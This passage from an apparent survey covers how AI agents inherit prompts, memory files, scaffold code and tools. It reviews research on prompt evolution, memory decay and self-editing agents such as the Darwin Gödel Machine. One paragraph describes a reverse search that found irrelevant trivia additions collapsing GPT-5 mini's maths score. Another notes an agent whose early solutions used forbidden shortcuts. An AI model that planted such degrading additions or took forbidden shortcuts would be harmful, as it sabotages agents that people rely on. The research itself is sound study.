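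On this benchmark, HotpotQA, the small open model Qwen3 8B improved from 42.33 to 62.33. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 45.23 to 54.85, and GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 53.03 to 65.22. Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen's weights by reinforcement learning, with 24,000 attempts per benchmark, and reached an average of 48.91. GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 attempts. All these figures come from GEPA's developers.

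The exception was AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where weight training raised Qwen's score from about 27 to 38 and GEPA raised it only to 32. That would fit the theory, because mathematical skill is harder to put into words than knowing what to search for. But GEPA's prompts raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on the same problems by ten points, and with so few problems neither result is very firm.

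Prompts that GEPA evolved using only Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 mini. They raised its average score by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 mini itself. An inherited prompt can therefore remain useful after a provider replaces the model.

Choosing prompts by their scores on a limited set of tasks could favour prompts that happen to suit those tasks. Yu and colleagues give a worst-case bound on this error. For prompts of up to 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, keeping the error under ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take about nine million examples. GEPA worked with far fewer, presumably because a prompt that a model writes for a stated reason is far from the worst case. But selection sometimes failed. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, Qwen scored 36.90 with the original prompt, 30.44 with the prompt from a search that always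 revised the best candidate, and 28.23 with the prompt from one that merged candidates. Both final prompts had done at least as well as the original on the selection tasks.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to look for harmless-looking additions that make a prompt worse. They found that adding a few pieces of trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 mini's success on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The prompt still contained the task and the required answer format, but the model ended most of its responses with the format's placeholder instead of an answer. Because they searched for harmful additions deliberately, the result is little evidence of what random rewording would do, but it shows that a few irrelevant sentences can disable an agent whose model works well.

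### Instruction files for coding agents

Many programmers keep a file such as AGENTS.md in a software project to tell coding agents how to work on it, and some agents have a command that writes one. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had added such files. Each agent worked both without a file and with one that its own model had written. On the smaller projects, it also worked with the developers' file.

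The model-written files lowered the success rate in five of the eight comparisons. The average drop was 0.5% on the well-known projects and 2% on the smaller ones, which could easily be chance. The increase in cost was much clearer, at 20% and 23% respectively. Developers' files raised success by 2.4% on average, which could also be chance, and increased cost by up to 19%. They did significantly better than the model-written files.

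The agents acted on the file's instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the cost. Most model-written files included a project overview, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini even used steps to find and reread a file already in its context window. Using a stronger model to write the file helped slightly on one set of tasks and hurt slightly on the other.

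By contrast, according to *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), an earlier study found that OpenAI's Codex agents used less time and fewer tokens when they had instruction files, but the study didn't control for how the text reached the agent. Gloaguen and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and all of their projects were in Python, which models know well, so a file might help more with an obscure language.

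Selection probably explains much of the contrast with GEPA. GEPA rejects most revisions that fail to raise the score, while a coding agent's set-up command writes one file and keeps it. These results suggest that if each agent in a lineage adds sensible-seeming instructions without testing them, success will hardly change and every copy will have to process the extra text.

### Copying the file and regenerating the text

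A program that copies a prompt file reproduces every character, so nothing is lost however many times the file is copied. A prompt can also pass through a model's output, if one agent explains its rules to another or writes them out again from its context window. The new agent then receives only what the older one happens to say. Flux, one of Bau Lab's agents, got its initial set-up through conversation with another agent rather than from a person.

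In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* (2024), Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues studied what happens to a text passed repeatedly through models. In the simplest version, they gave a model a text and used each reply as the next input. They counted a text as self-replicating once it had appeared at least four times at regular intervals. Qwen 1.5, with half a billion parameters, produced such a text after a median of 13 rounds, and TinyDolphin, with 1.1 billion, after 21. Mistral, with 7 billion, took 191 rounds on average.

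The surviving texts had little in common with the initial ones. Starting from a string of random characters, TinyDolphin and Qwen were soon repeating offers of help. Mistral kept writing about ethical collaboration on AI but continued to swap words such as "essential" and "vital", so its text reproduced in meaning long before it did so word for word. Stenzel and colleagues distinguish these two standards of copying, and a file copy meets the stricter, word-for-word standard.

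In another experiment, several models took turns rewriting a small pool of texts. TinyDolphin answered in English whatever the language of the input, and the pool soon contained only English. One pool started with passages from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in different languages and, after more than 900 messages, consisted of comments on faulty web-page code.

These models were small, and they were replying to the text as a chat message, not following a request to copy it. A current model clearly instructed to repeat a page would do far better. But small losses add up when nobody compares the result with the original. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of dropping a particular warning, it has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. An agent can avoid most of this loss by editing single lines of its prompt file, which leaves the other lines exact, instead of asking the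 model for a complete new version.

### What a prompt carries well and poorly

A system prompt works best for things the model could easily do but can't guess. It can state whom the agent works for and what it should achieve, how formal its messages should be, or which command runs the tests in an unusual project. It also works well for procedures if the model can carry out each step, as with GEPA's advice on the second search. A warning can keep every later copy from repeating a mistake, but the model has to process that extra line even in tasks where the warning doesn't apply.

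Missing skills are much harder to pass on. Telling a model to sort in descending order didn't help when it had learned only to look for the smallest digit first. A prompt can sometimes get around this by breaking a task into steps the model knows, and a capable model knows enough steps to handle many tasks this way. Failed prompts alone can't show where this approach stops working. Petrov and colleagues suggest training a prefix instead, and treating failure as a sign that the model probably lacks a skill the task needs.

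## Memory files

People usually write an agent's system prompt before the agent starts work, but the agent writes most of its memory files as it works. A copy that receives those files starts with whatever its parent learned (the Lamarckian case), including anything the parent got wrong.

Memory files hold raw records, abstractions or both. A raw record describes the request, the agent's actions and the result for one task. An abstraction is a rule, summary or procedure that a model infers from such records. For example, from the record "The server rejected our 12 MB file", a model might infer the rule "The server rejects files over 10 MB". The rule could be wrong even though the record is accurate.

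### From an event to the context window

An event affects a later run only if the agent stores it, keeps the important part when condensing its notes, retrieves it at the right time and places it where the model will use it. Content can get lost or distorted at each step.

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured some of these losses in memory systems for chat assistants. They generated long conversations with 20 invented users and listed about 15,000 facts for the systems to remember. Of the five systems whose stored facts they could inspect, four captured fewer than 45% of the new facts, and the fifth, MemOS, captured 74%. None scored above 62% for the accuracy of what it stored. In one example, a user who has become fascinated by parrots mentions having disliked them before, and the system stores the dislike.

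Condensing also means revising old entries. Every system except MemOS missed more than half of the necessary updates, often because it had never stored the original fact. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) points out that a rule that worked in one task may depend on conditions that are absent from the next. A short version of the rule can easily leave those conditions out.

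A large memory won't fit in the context window, so a program has to choose what to load. It typically converts the current task and each memory entry into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It then loads the few entries closest to the task. But tasks that look alike can need different actions. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that some records closely matched the current task but gave the agent little useful guidance.

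Even a relevant entry in the context window may have no effect. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports that models find information less reliably in the middle of a long context than near its beginning or end, and that irrelevant text competes for their attention. Some agents therefore keep most of their notes in files outside the window and open them only when needed. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents with very long contexts, includes tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting such files.

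Irrelevant text can also make a memory system worse at storing facts. When Chen and colleagues padded each user's history to a million tokens with unrelated conversation, the share of facts captured by the memory system Mem0 fell from 43% to 3%. Another system, MemOS, captured 82%, more than it had without the padding, but it also stored more of the false statements that the researchers had planted in the assistant's replies. Some of the researchers work at MemTensor, apparently the company behind MemOS, so its lead over Mem0 needs independent confirmation.

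### Gains from stored experience

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ACE, which uses one model in three roles. The model attempts a task, reviews the attempt for lessons, and turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary program code adds the entries to the memory and removes near-duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole file. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the model has marked it as helpful or harmful.

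AppWorld tests an agent's ability to write code that operates simulated everyday apps such as email. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 42.4% on it without memory and 59.4% with ACE entries drawn from training tasks whose answers it could see. Without the answers, it reached 57.2% by learning from whether its code ran. GEPA, the prompt-improvement method, reached 46.4% in the same comparison. DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three of ACE's roles, so no stronger model contributed to the gain.

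Results without reliable feedback were mixed. In a test of labelling terms in financial documents, DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it built up its memory during the test without seeing any answers. On financial calculations, its score rose 11 points under the same conditions.

Another group, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), also found mixed results for ACE in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. Without answers, ACE raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 54% to 79% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, but left it at 52% on AppWorld. Loading all the raw records instead gave 90% on ALFWorld and 59% on AppWorld.

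Wang, Panaganti and Zhou made a similar comparison with three open-weight models on household, shopping and science tasks. An agent without memory averaged about 41%. Stored abstractions raised this to 49.0% and raw records to 53.5%. Their own method, which averaged 59.9%, stores only raw records. For each new task, the agent either uses the relevant records directly or has the model derive guidance from them, which it then discards. When they stored the guidance instead, Llama-4-Scout's score on the household tasks dropped from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its score without memory.

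Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Darwinian Memory*, apply selection to the entries themselves. Their agents operate Android apps, and each entry contains a short plan and the actions that carried it out. The survival value of an entry is

S = [ln(1 + n) + v] × 1/(1 + exp(β(Δt − T))) × 1/(1 + γK).

Here n is the number of times the agent has reused the entry, v is a bonus for new entries, Δt is the time since the last use, and T is a half-life that grows with reuse. K is the number of times the entry failed a check after use, and β and γ set the strength of the penalties for disuse and failure. If γ = 1 and we ignore age and the bonus, an entry with 20 uses and four failures scores ln(21)/5, or about 0.61. An entry with one use and no failures scores ln 2, or about 0.69, so it ranks higher.

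When the memory is full, the program normally deletes the entries with the lowest values. The agent also occasionally ignores a good entry and attempts the job from scratch. If it succeeds in fewer steps, the new version replaces the old one. Mi and colleagues report an average gain of 18.0% in success rate across several base models on AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 apps. This process selects among entries in one agent's memory, not among copies, but a copy would inherit the surviving entries.

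### Evolving the memory program

The code that stores and retrieves entries can change too. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues, 2026) describes MAPE, a system that starts with very simple memory programs, including one that stores nothing. A language-model agent picks parent programs from an archive, writes a modified version and states why it should work better. MAPE briefly checks the new program for crashes, then tests it on questions about long conversations, and another agent looks for the causes of any failures. MAPE archives weak programs along with strong ones, so a later version can build on any of them.

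On LoCoMo, a set of such questions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 87.9% with the best evolved program. The best of five hand-designed memory systems scored 80.8%, no better than putting the whole conversation in the context window (80.9%). On LongMemEval, which has longer histories, Qwen3-30B scored 77.0% with an evolved program, 59.5% with the best hand-designed system and 66.0% with a plain search over the original messages. The scores for the evolved programs may be slightly too high, because Ding and colleagues chose among the final programs using the same questions they report results on. The gains also reflect the design work of the agents that wrote the programs.

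The evolved programs tended to keep the original conversations, which preserved details that extracted notes left out. They also processed the retrieved text before the model answered, using different methods for different kinds of question. Adding this processing step improved all five hand-designed systems.

A memory program can suit one base model better than another. One evolved program left the model to work out dates from phrases such as "last Friday". When Qwen3-30B replaced GPT-4.1 mini, this program's score on questions about time fell from 79.8% to 43.8%. Another program, which worked out the dates before passing the text to the model, fell only from 79.8% to 70.9%.

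### Errors that come back

A model that has a similar earlier task in its context window tends to produce a similar answer. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience-following", and it is equally strong whether the earlier answer was right or wrong. They compared several rules for what to store, mostly using GPT-4o-mini as the base model.

| What the agent stores | Health-record queries | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
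|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its initial examples | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every attempt | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Attempts that pass a check against the right answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. The strictest rule did best on all three tasks, but it relied on an answer key, which stood in for a human reviewer. Deleting records that agents had rarely used or that had led to poor results raised the health-record score further, to 42.88%, and left 248 records instead of 1,012. Deletion also needs a good judge. When a language model was the judge, deleting records that seemed to give poor results lowered the score for detecting attacks from 60.67% to 53.08%.

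Deleting a wrong rule may not remove the error. If an agent has followed the rule and recorded what it did, a model that later derives rules from those records may produce the same one again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this "error reproduction". They flagged stored rules associated with lower success and found that, in most of six settings, rules derived from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged. This fits their explanation, but harder tasks could produce the same pattern, and they don't report how many rules were in each group.

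A separate experiment tested the direct effect of wrong rules. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks and succeeded on 23% without notes, 40% with correct notes written by GPT-5.5 and 20% with incorrect ones. The drop with incorrect notes is only about one task, so the experiment is much better evidence that correct notes help than that incorrect ones hurt.

### Wear from rewriting

Notes can also deteriorate even when the experience they record was sound. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give an example from Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model rewrites its whole memory after each task. On AppWorld, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without any memory.

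The loss can also be gradual. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI Stream, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only ten of the 19 with the notes in its context window. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the updating must have caused the loss.

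They repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of the puzzles on an average attempt and solved every puzzle at least once. With notes from the first round, it averaged 55.1% and solved 66.7% at least once. By the tenth round, these figures had fallen to 38.5% and 60.6%. If they selected the 33 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them in those same ten attempts, the selection partly explains why it solved every puzzle without memory, but it can't explain the later drop in the average from 55.1% to 38.5%.

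Another experiment restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when updating its notes.

| How the notes change | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| The model can rewrite old notes | 43.2% |
| It can only add notes, but sees the old ones | 50.0% |
| It can add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| It can only add notes and doesn't see the old ones | 70.0% |
| The agent keeps raw records instead | 76.6% |

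The influence of earlier notes on later ones may matter more than rewriting, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe as the most damaging single step. Preventing rewriting gained only 6.8 points by itself, and hiding the old notes gained another 20.

Newer models have the same problem. A coding agent with full control of its notes improved from 78% to 80% when running GPT-5.5, then declined to 68% by step 400. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than with no memory. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it rose from 28% to 40% but ended at 18%.

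A larger memory can make an agent perform worse. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, one system's success rate fell from 0.64 with notes from eight examples to 0.20 with notes from 128, the same as with no memory. A crowded context window alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens in a separate test changed accuracy by less than four points. The content of the notes clearly mattered, since removing a single procedure from one shopping memory raised the success rate. That procedure had led the agent to keep clicking through to the next page instead of buying anything.

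### One wrong note in ten copies

Suppose an agent processes invoices from a supplier that writes dates with the month first. It reads 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March, and writes in MEMORY.md that this supplier puts the day first. Someone then makes ten copies of the agent. The next invoice has the date 05/06, meaning 6 May. All ten copies load the note and read the date as 5 June, so a majority vote among them would not catch the error.

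Now take ten agents that don't have the note. Each has to work out the format for itself, and each independently gets it wrong with probability 0.2. The probability that at least six are wrong is

Σⱼ₌₆¹⁰ C(10, j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ʲ ≈ 0.006,

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose which j agents are wrong. A majority vote therefore gives the wrong date about 0.6% of the time, with a five–five tie in another 2.6% of cases.

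If the parent also had a 20% chance of misreading the format, and its copies always follow its note, then each copy is wrong 20% of the time, so average reliability is 80% in both groups. But the copies are either all right or all wrong, so their vote is wrong 20% of the time, over thirty times as often as the independent agents' vote. It hardly helps if each copy ignores the note one time in ten and gets the date right, because when the note is wrong, the vote is still wrong more than 99% of the time.

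The 0.6% figure is a best case, because ten agents on one base model share whatever mistakes its weights make likely and so are never fully independent. The copies can also make the error look better supported than it is. If each writes in its own log that the supplier puts the day first, ten entries will agree, all based on a single misreading. Asking the supplier would reveal the mistake, and so would an invoice dated 05/23, since there is no twenty-third month.

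### New information and reminders

The supplier's date format is a local detail that the model can't work out from its weights. It knows both conventions but not which one this supplier uses. The model also can't work out facts that changed after training. *Position* (2026), which argues that agents should revise their own stored state, gives the example of an agent that calculates response times from a company's server logs. The agent starts to fail when a logging update renames a field. A note of the new name gives it information that the model can't already know.

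Earlier solutions can be new information or reminders, depending on how easily the model could find them again. Having the model retry the problems without the memory can help show which they are, though the retries may miss a rare success. The strict rule in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues does add outside information, because every decision to keep or discard an attempt depends on whether the answer was right.

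In the experiment with 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 could already solve every puzzle without its notes, so it had little to learn from them. At best, they could remind it of a method, and in practice they misled it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues expect memory to help most where a task needs detailed domain knowledge, complex tools or strategies specific to one environment. For HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several documents, they consider short general instructions more useful than a long memory, and for some number games a single reusable rule may be enough.

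The local details that make memory useful are also the most likely to become wrong. Mi and colleagues warn that outdated entries accumulate as "toxic priors" when apps change their layout. A copy that works for a different company can have this problem from its first day, because the parent's notes on date formats and field names may never have been true there.

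## Scaffold code and tool libraries

An agent's control code is the program that calls the model. It determines what goes into the context window, how a task is divided, which tools the model can use, what happens after a failure, how results are checked and when the agent stops. A model can overlook an instruction to test its work, but if the control code runs the tests, they happen every time. Ren and colleagues describe the whole scaffold as a controller that constructs context, selects actions and enforces constraints.

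The code of an agent that repairs software might ask the model for one solution, accept it and stop. Another version might run the project's tests after each attempt, restore the original files if the tests fail, and stop after five failed attempts. Both versions can use the same model and prompt. If a parent switches from the first version to the second, every later run of every copy can make up to five attempts, and hard tasks can cost up to five times as much. If the new version crashes at start-up, every copy that inherits it will crash too, and none will be able to repair the mistake.

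### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a language-model agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent that edits its own code to produce modified versions of itself. The base model's weights stay fixed.

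The initial agent had two tools. One ran commands, and the other displayed or overwrote whole files. From there, the DGM repeats a cycle.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request for a new feature.
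3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code. The result is the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents go on to a set of 200.
5. The DGM adds the child to the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. It discards the others.

In the first step, each agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

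w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is its score as a fraction and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four working children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children gets about 0.047, so it is roughly half as likely to be the next parent. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are almost equally likely. Only an agent with a perfect score has no chance at all.

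One run used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that people have checked can be solved, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model. After 80 children, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from the initial agent's 20.0%. A second run used Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The initial agent did about equally well on both sets, so selection probably favoured an agent that was lucky or happened to suit the selection tasks.

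OpenHands, a human-designed open-source agent, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same version of Claude. The DGM had therefore caught up with a good human design, in a run that took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The DGM also used o1, so the gain doesn't come from Claude's weights alone. The input to o1 included the hidden tests used to check solutions, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the edits by hand and found no sign that any agent had memorised answers.

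### What the descendants inherited

The best SWE-bench agent inherited several features from its ancestors. One ancestor added a check that rejects a patch (the model's proposed changes to a project) if it is empty or changes only test files. After a rejection, the code restores the project and calls the model again, up to three times in all, with a note explaining what was wrong with the earlier attempts. Another ancestor changed the file tool to show a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file. Later edits let the agent replace a single piece of text without overwriting the file, generate several solutions and have a model pick the best, and consider earlier attempts when making new ones.

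None of these features adds knowledge about programming. Viewing only part of a file keeps irrelevant text out of the context window, which helps the model use abilities it already has. Retrying and generating multiple solutions use more computation. The better agents generally cost more to run, although some expensive ones performed worse than cheaper ones.

The best agent's lineage also included two agents that scored lower than their parents but had better descendants. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended the lineage at the first of these.

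### Runs without self-editing or an archive

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the DGM with three restricted versions. In one, the initial agent made every edit, so improvements to later agents couldn't improve the editing. Another had no archive and always edited the latest agent that still worked. The third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. An earlier system, described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), chooses parents in much the same way, using a score that combines benchmark results, running time and cost.

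| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

Without the archive, the score hardly improved on SWE-bench and didn't improve on Polyglot. One bad edit that leaves the agent working is enough to hold back every later version, because the agent can't return to an earlier one. The full DGM averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the figures for the restricted versions appear to come from single runs.

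Nearly half of the full DGM's children could no longer edit code, even though a strong reasoning model had diagnosed a failure and a capable coding model had written the edit for each one.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalyses the DGM runs and doesn't find the compounding improvement that the DGM's developers expected, with better agents making better edits. The gain from an edit was no larger when the parent had a higher score, and the average change in score fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. However, the share of edits that produced a working agent did rise on SWE-bench, from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the initial agent edited all its descendants, that share fell from 42% to 23%. Across both benchmarks, the odds that the initial agent's edit would work fell by about 60% for each ten-point increase in the parent's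 score.

The initial agent may have struggled because it could change a file only by overwriting all of it, which gets riskier as the code grows. Children of the full DGM inherited tools better suited to editing their own code. Self-editing seems to have helped by producing fewer broken children. The children that worked showed no sign of larger improvements.

### Scores as a guide to descendants

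*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, finds that high-scoring agents are often not promising ancestors, contrary to the assumption behind the DGM's choice of parents. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that an agent that performs well now may produce weaker descendants than one that seems less capable.

Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks by retrying each one five times, but its code is tangled and most edits break it. Agent B solves only 42%, but it has a reliable tool for changing single lines. A's children mostly fail, while B's children reach 50% and its grandchildren 60%. If the system selects agents only by their own scores, it will put most of its effort into A.

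The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead judges an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Its measure, clade metaproductivity, combines the benchmark results of an agent's descendants. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to reproduce the behaviour of the theoretical Gödel machine. The true value can't be known in advance because most of the descendants don't exist yet, so HGM estimates it from those that do.

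According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the HGM represents each clade's likely success rate by a probability distribution that narrows as results come in. It draws a random value from each distribution and uses the draws to decide which agent to extend, a method called Thompson sampling. If all success rates are equally plausible at the start, a clade with 30 successes in 60 attempts typically produces draws between 0.44 and 0.56, while one with three successes in five attempts typically produces draws between 0.40 and 0.75. The second clade therefore gets frequent chances, even though its results so far might be luck. If its next descendants fail, its draws fall too and the HGM turns to other clades.

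The reanalysis of the DGM fits this finding, since high-scoring parents didn't make more useful edits. But choosing better parents may do more to save effort than to raise the final score. In a 2026 comparison on 60 programming tasks, the best HGM agents averaged 88.3% and the best DGM agents 86.7%, a difference of one task. The HGM took less than 16 hours per run and the DGM about 43.

### Better edits

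Other successors of the DGM try to improve the edits themselves. The DGM diagnoses failures using fixed instructions that people wrote for programming tasks. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system in which the agent can also rewrite these instructions, which makes the system easier to use outside programming. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how agents from different lineages handled the same task to find which features caused the difference in results. A child can then inherit a feature that first appeared in another lineage.

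Most edits still produce poor agents. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) tested every child in several coding runs of the Hyperagents system on the same ten tasks. In the median run, the children solved an average of 17.0% of the tasks, and only 5.0% of the generations solved the four needed to qualify for a full evaluation. Adding a component that predicts the effect of an edit raised these figures to 29.5% and 45.0%. Much of the gain may come from revision itself, since revising every draft once without predictions gave 29.25%, while doing so with predictions gave 36.5%.

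### Edits that help one task and harm another

Control code applies to all of an agent's tasks, so an edit that helps with one task can hurt another. An extra round of checking might catch an error in a data file but make a slow compilation run out of time. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this cross-task interference. They found that many changes to prompts and tools help on a small set of tasks but lower the score on the full benchmark.

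Their system evolves the scaffold of Monet, an agent that belongs to the software company Salesforce. If Δₜ is the change in success rate on task t from parent to child, DarwinX calculates

g = Σₜ Δₜ and R = Σₜ max(0, −Δₜ).

The first sum, g, is the net gain, and the second, R, adds up only the losses. A child is acceptable if g is positive and R is at most a set limit. Suppose a child succeeds 60 percentage points more often on one task and 20 points less often on each of two others. Then g is 0.2 and R is 0.4. A rule based on the average would accept the child, but DarwinX would reject it if the limit were 0.3. A language model also reviews the evidence, and a child must pass a second test on the tasks its lineage could already solve before it can become a parent.

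With GPT-5.5 as the base model, this process raised Monet's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 75.5% to 83.2%. The final agent did better than the original on 36 tasks, the same on 43 and worse on nine, even though the process was designed to prevent such losses. Thirty tasks improved by at least ten points, and six got worse by at least that much. With so few attempts per task, chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions.

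On WebArena-Infinity, a set of tasks in web applications, DarwinX kept 26 edits and reversed 36. It also tried several times to merge improvements from different lineages, and reversed every merge. Monet's score rose from 43.5% to 93.0% with fixed weights. The starting score was low partly because Monet was originally a coding agent and many of its early solutions used forbidden shortcuts, which count as failures in these figures. GPT-5.5 scored 86.1% in Browser Use, a scaffold made for web tasks, so most of Monet's 49.5-point gain brought it up to the level of an existing design.

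A third benchmark shows how much selection can inflate an agent's score. On the tasks that DarwinX used to choose among versions of Monet, the score rose from 50.5% to 100%. On 41 new tasks of the same kind, the number solved rose from 25 to 28, which could easily be due to chance.

In the Terminal-Bench run, Monet's lineage gained seven written skills, all of which are instructions for the agent to work out what an acceptable result is and check its own result before finishing. On the six newly solved tasks, the agent's median token use rose from 89,000 to 380,000. This suggests that better checking kept the model working where it had previously stopped too early. But some of the gain may have come from outside the base model, because when no version of Monet could solve a task, DarwinX could base an edit on a stronger solver's successful attempt.

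### Evolution without benchmark scores

Testing hundreds of agents is expensive, and it favours edits that suit the test. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, asked whether an agent could choose its own edits without trying the results on any tasks. In their method, ELITE, the base model looks for weaknesses in the agent's code and proposes seven improvements. It implements each one separately, starting from the same parent agent. It reads the resulting programs, decides which changes would work together, and writes a single child that combines them. Automatic checks confirm that the child starts, can call its tools and gets through its main steps. If the child fails these checks, the method keeps the parent.

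In one generation, one edit let the agent read long outputs in full and another added a report of whether a command had succeeded. ELITE combined the two edits, so the child could return 100,000 lines of output along with the command's exit code.

Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and the HGM on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running each system three times. This is a cleaner test of fixed weights than the original DGM experiment, because the same model made the edits and solved the tasks. The DGM and the HGM selected agents by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. None of the systems used the other two benchmarks during evolution.

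| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |

The DGM and the HGM improved by more than 26 points on the tasks they had used for selection and hardly changed elsewhere. ELITE gained almost as much on SWE-bench Pro and kept some of the gain on the other benchmarks. In another version of the experiment, the system tested all seven edits on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best instead of combining them. It scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, above ELITE, but only 70.0% and 62.0% on the other two benchmarks. This result comes from a single run, but it also suggests that selection on a fixed set of tasks produces agents that suit those tasks.

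The automatic checks were essential because the base model's own judgement of its edits was not enough to prevent damage. Without the checks, the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, about the same as the initial agent, and scored 13 to 19 points lower than it on the other benchmarks.

In the first successful generation of one run, six of the seven children with separate edits scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and the seventh scored 3.3%. The child that combined the edits scored 81.7%, and all later generations together added only five points. Because six different edits helped about equally, the initial agent probably had some simple handicap that many changes could remove.

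An agent that starts with a better scaffold might therefore have less to gain. Ren, Rong and colleagues also started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the base model. After ten rounds, six of which produced an accepted child, the agent's score had risen from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot. The first accepted child gained less than two points, so this improvement was more gradual. This was only one run, and the gain on SWE-bench Pro amounts to seven tasks.

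### Tool libraries

Changes to control code affect how an agent approaches every task. A tool library contains programs and written procedures that the agent uses only for particular jobs. Once an agent has a tested program for a job, its copies don't have to solve that problem again.

This can improve reliability as well as save computation. If a job takes five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the job about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If a dependable program takes over three of the steps, that rises to 81% (0.9²). The model still has to recognise when to use the program and give it the right input.

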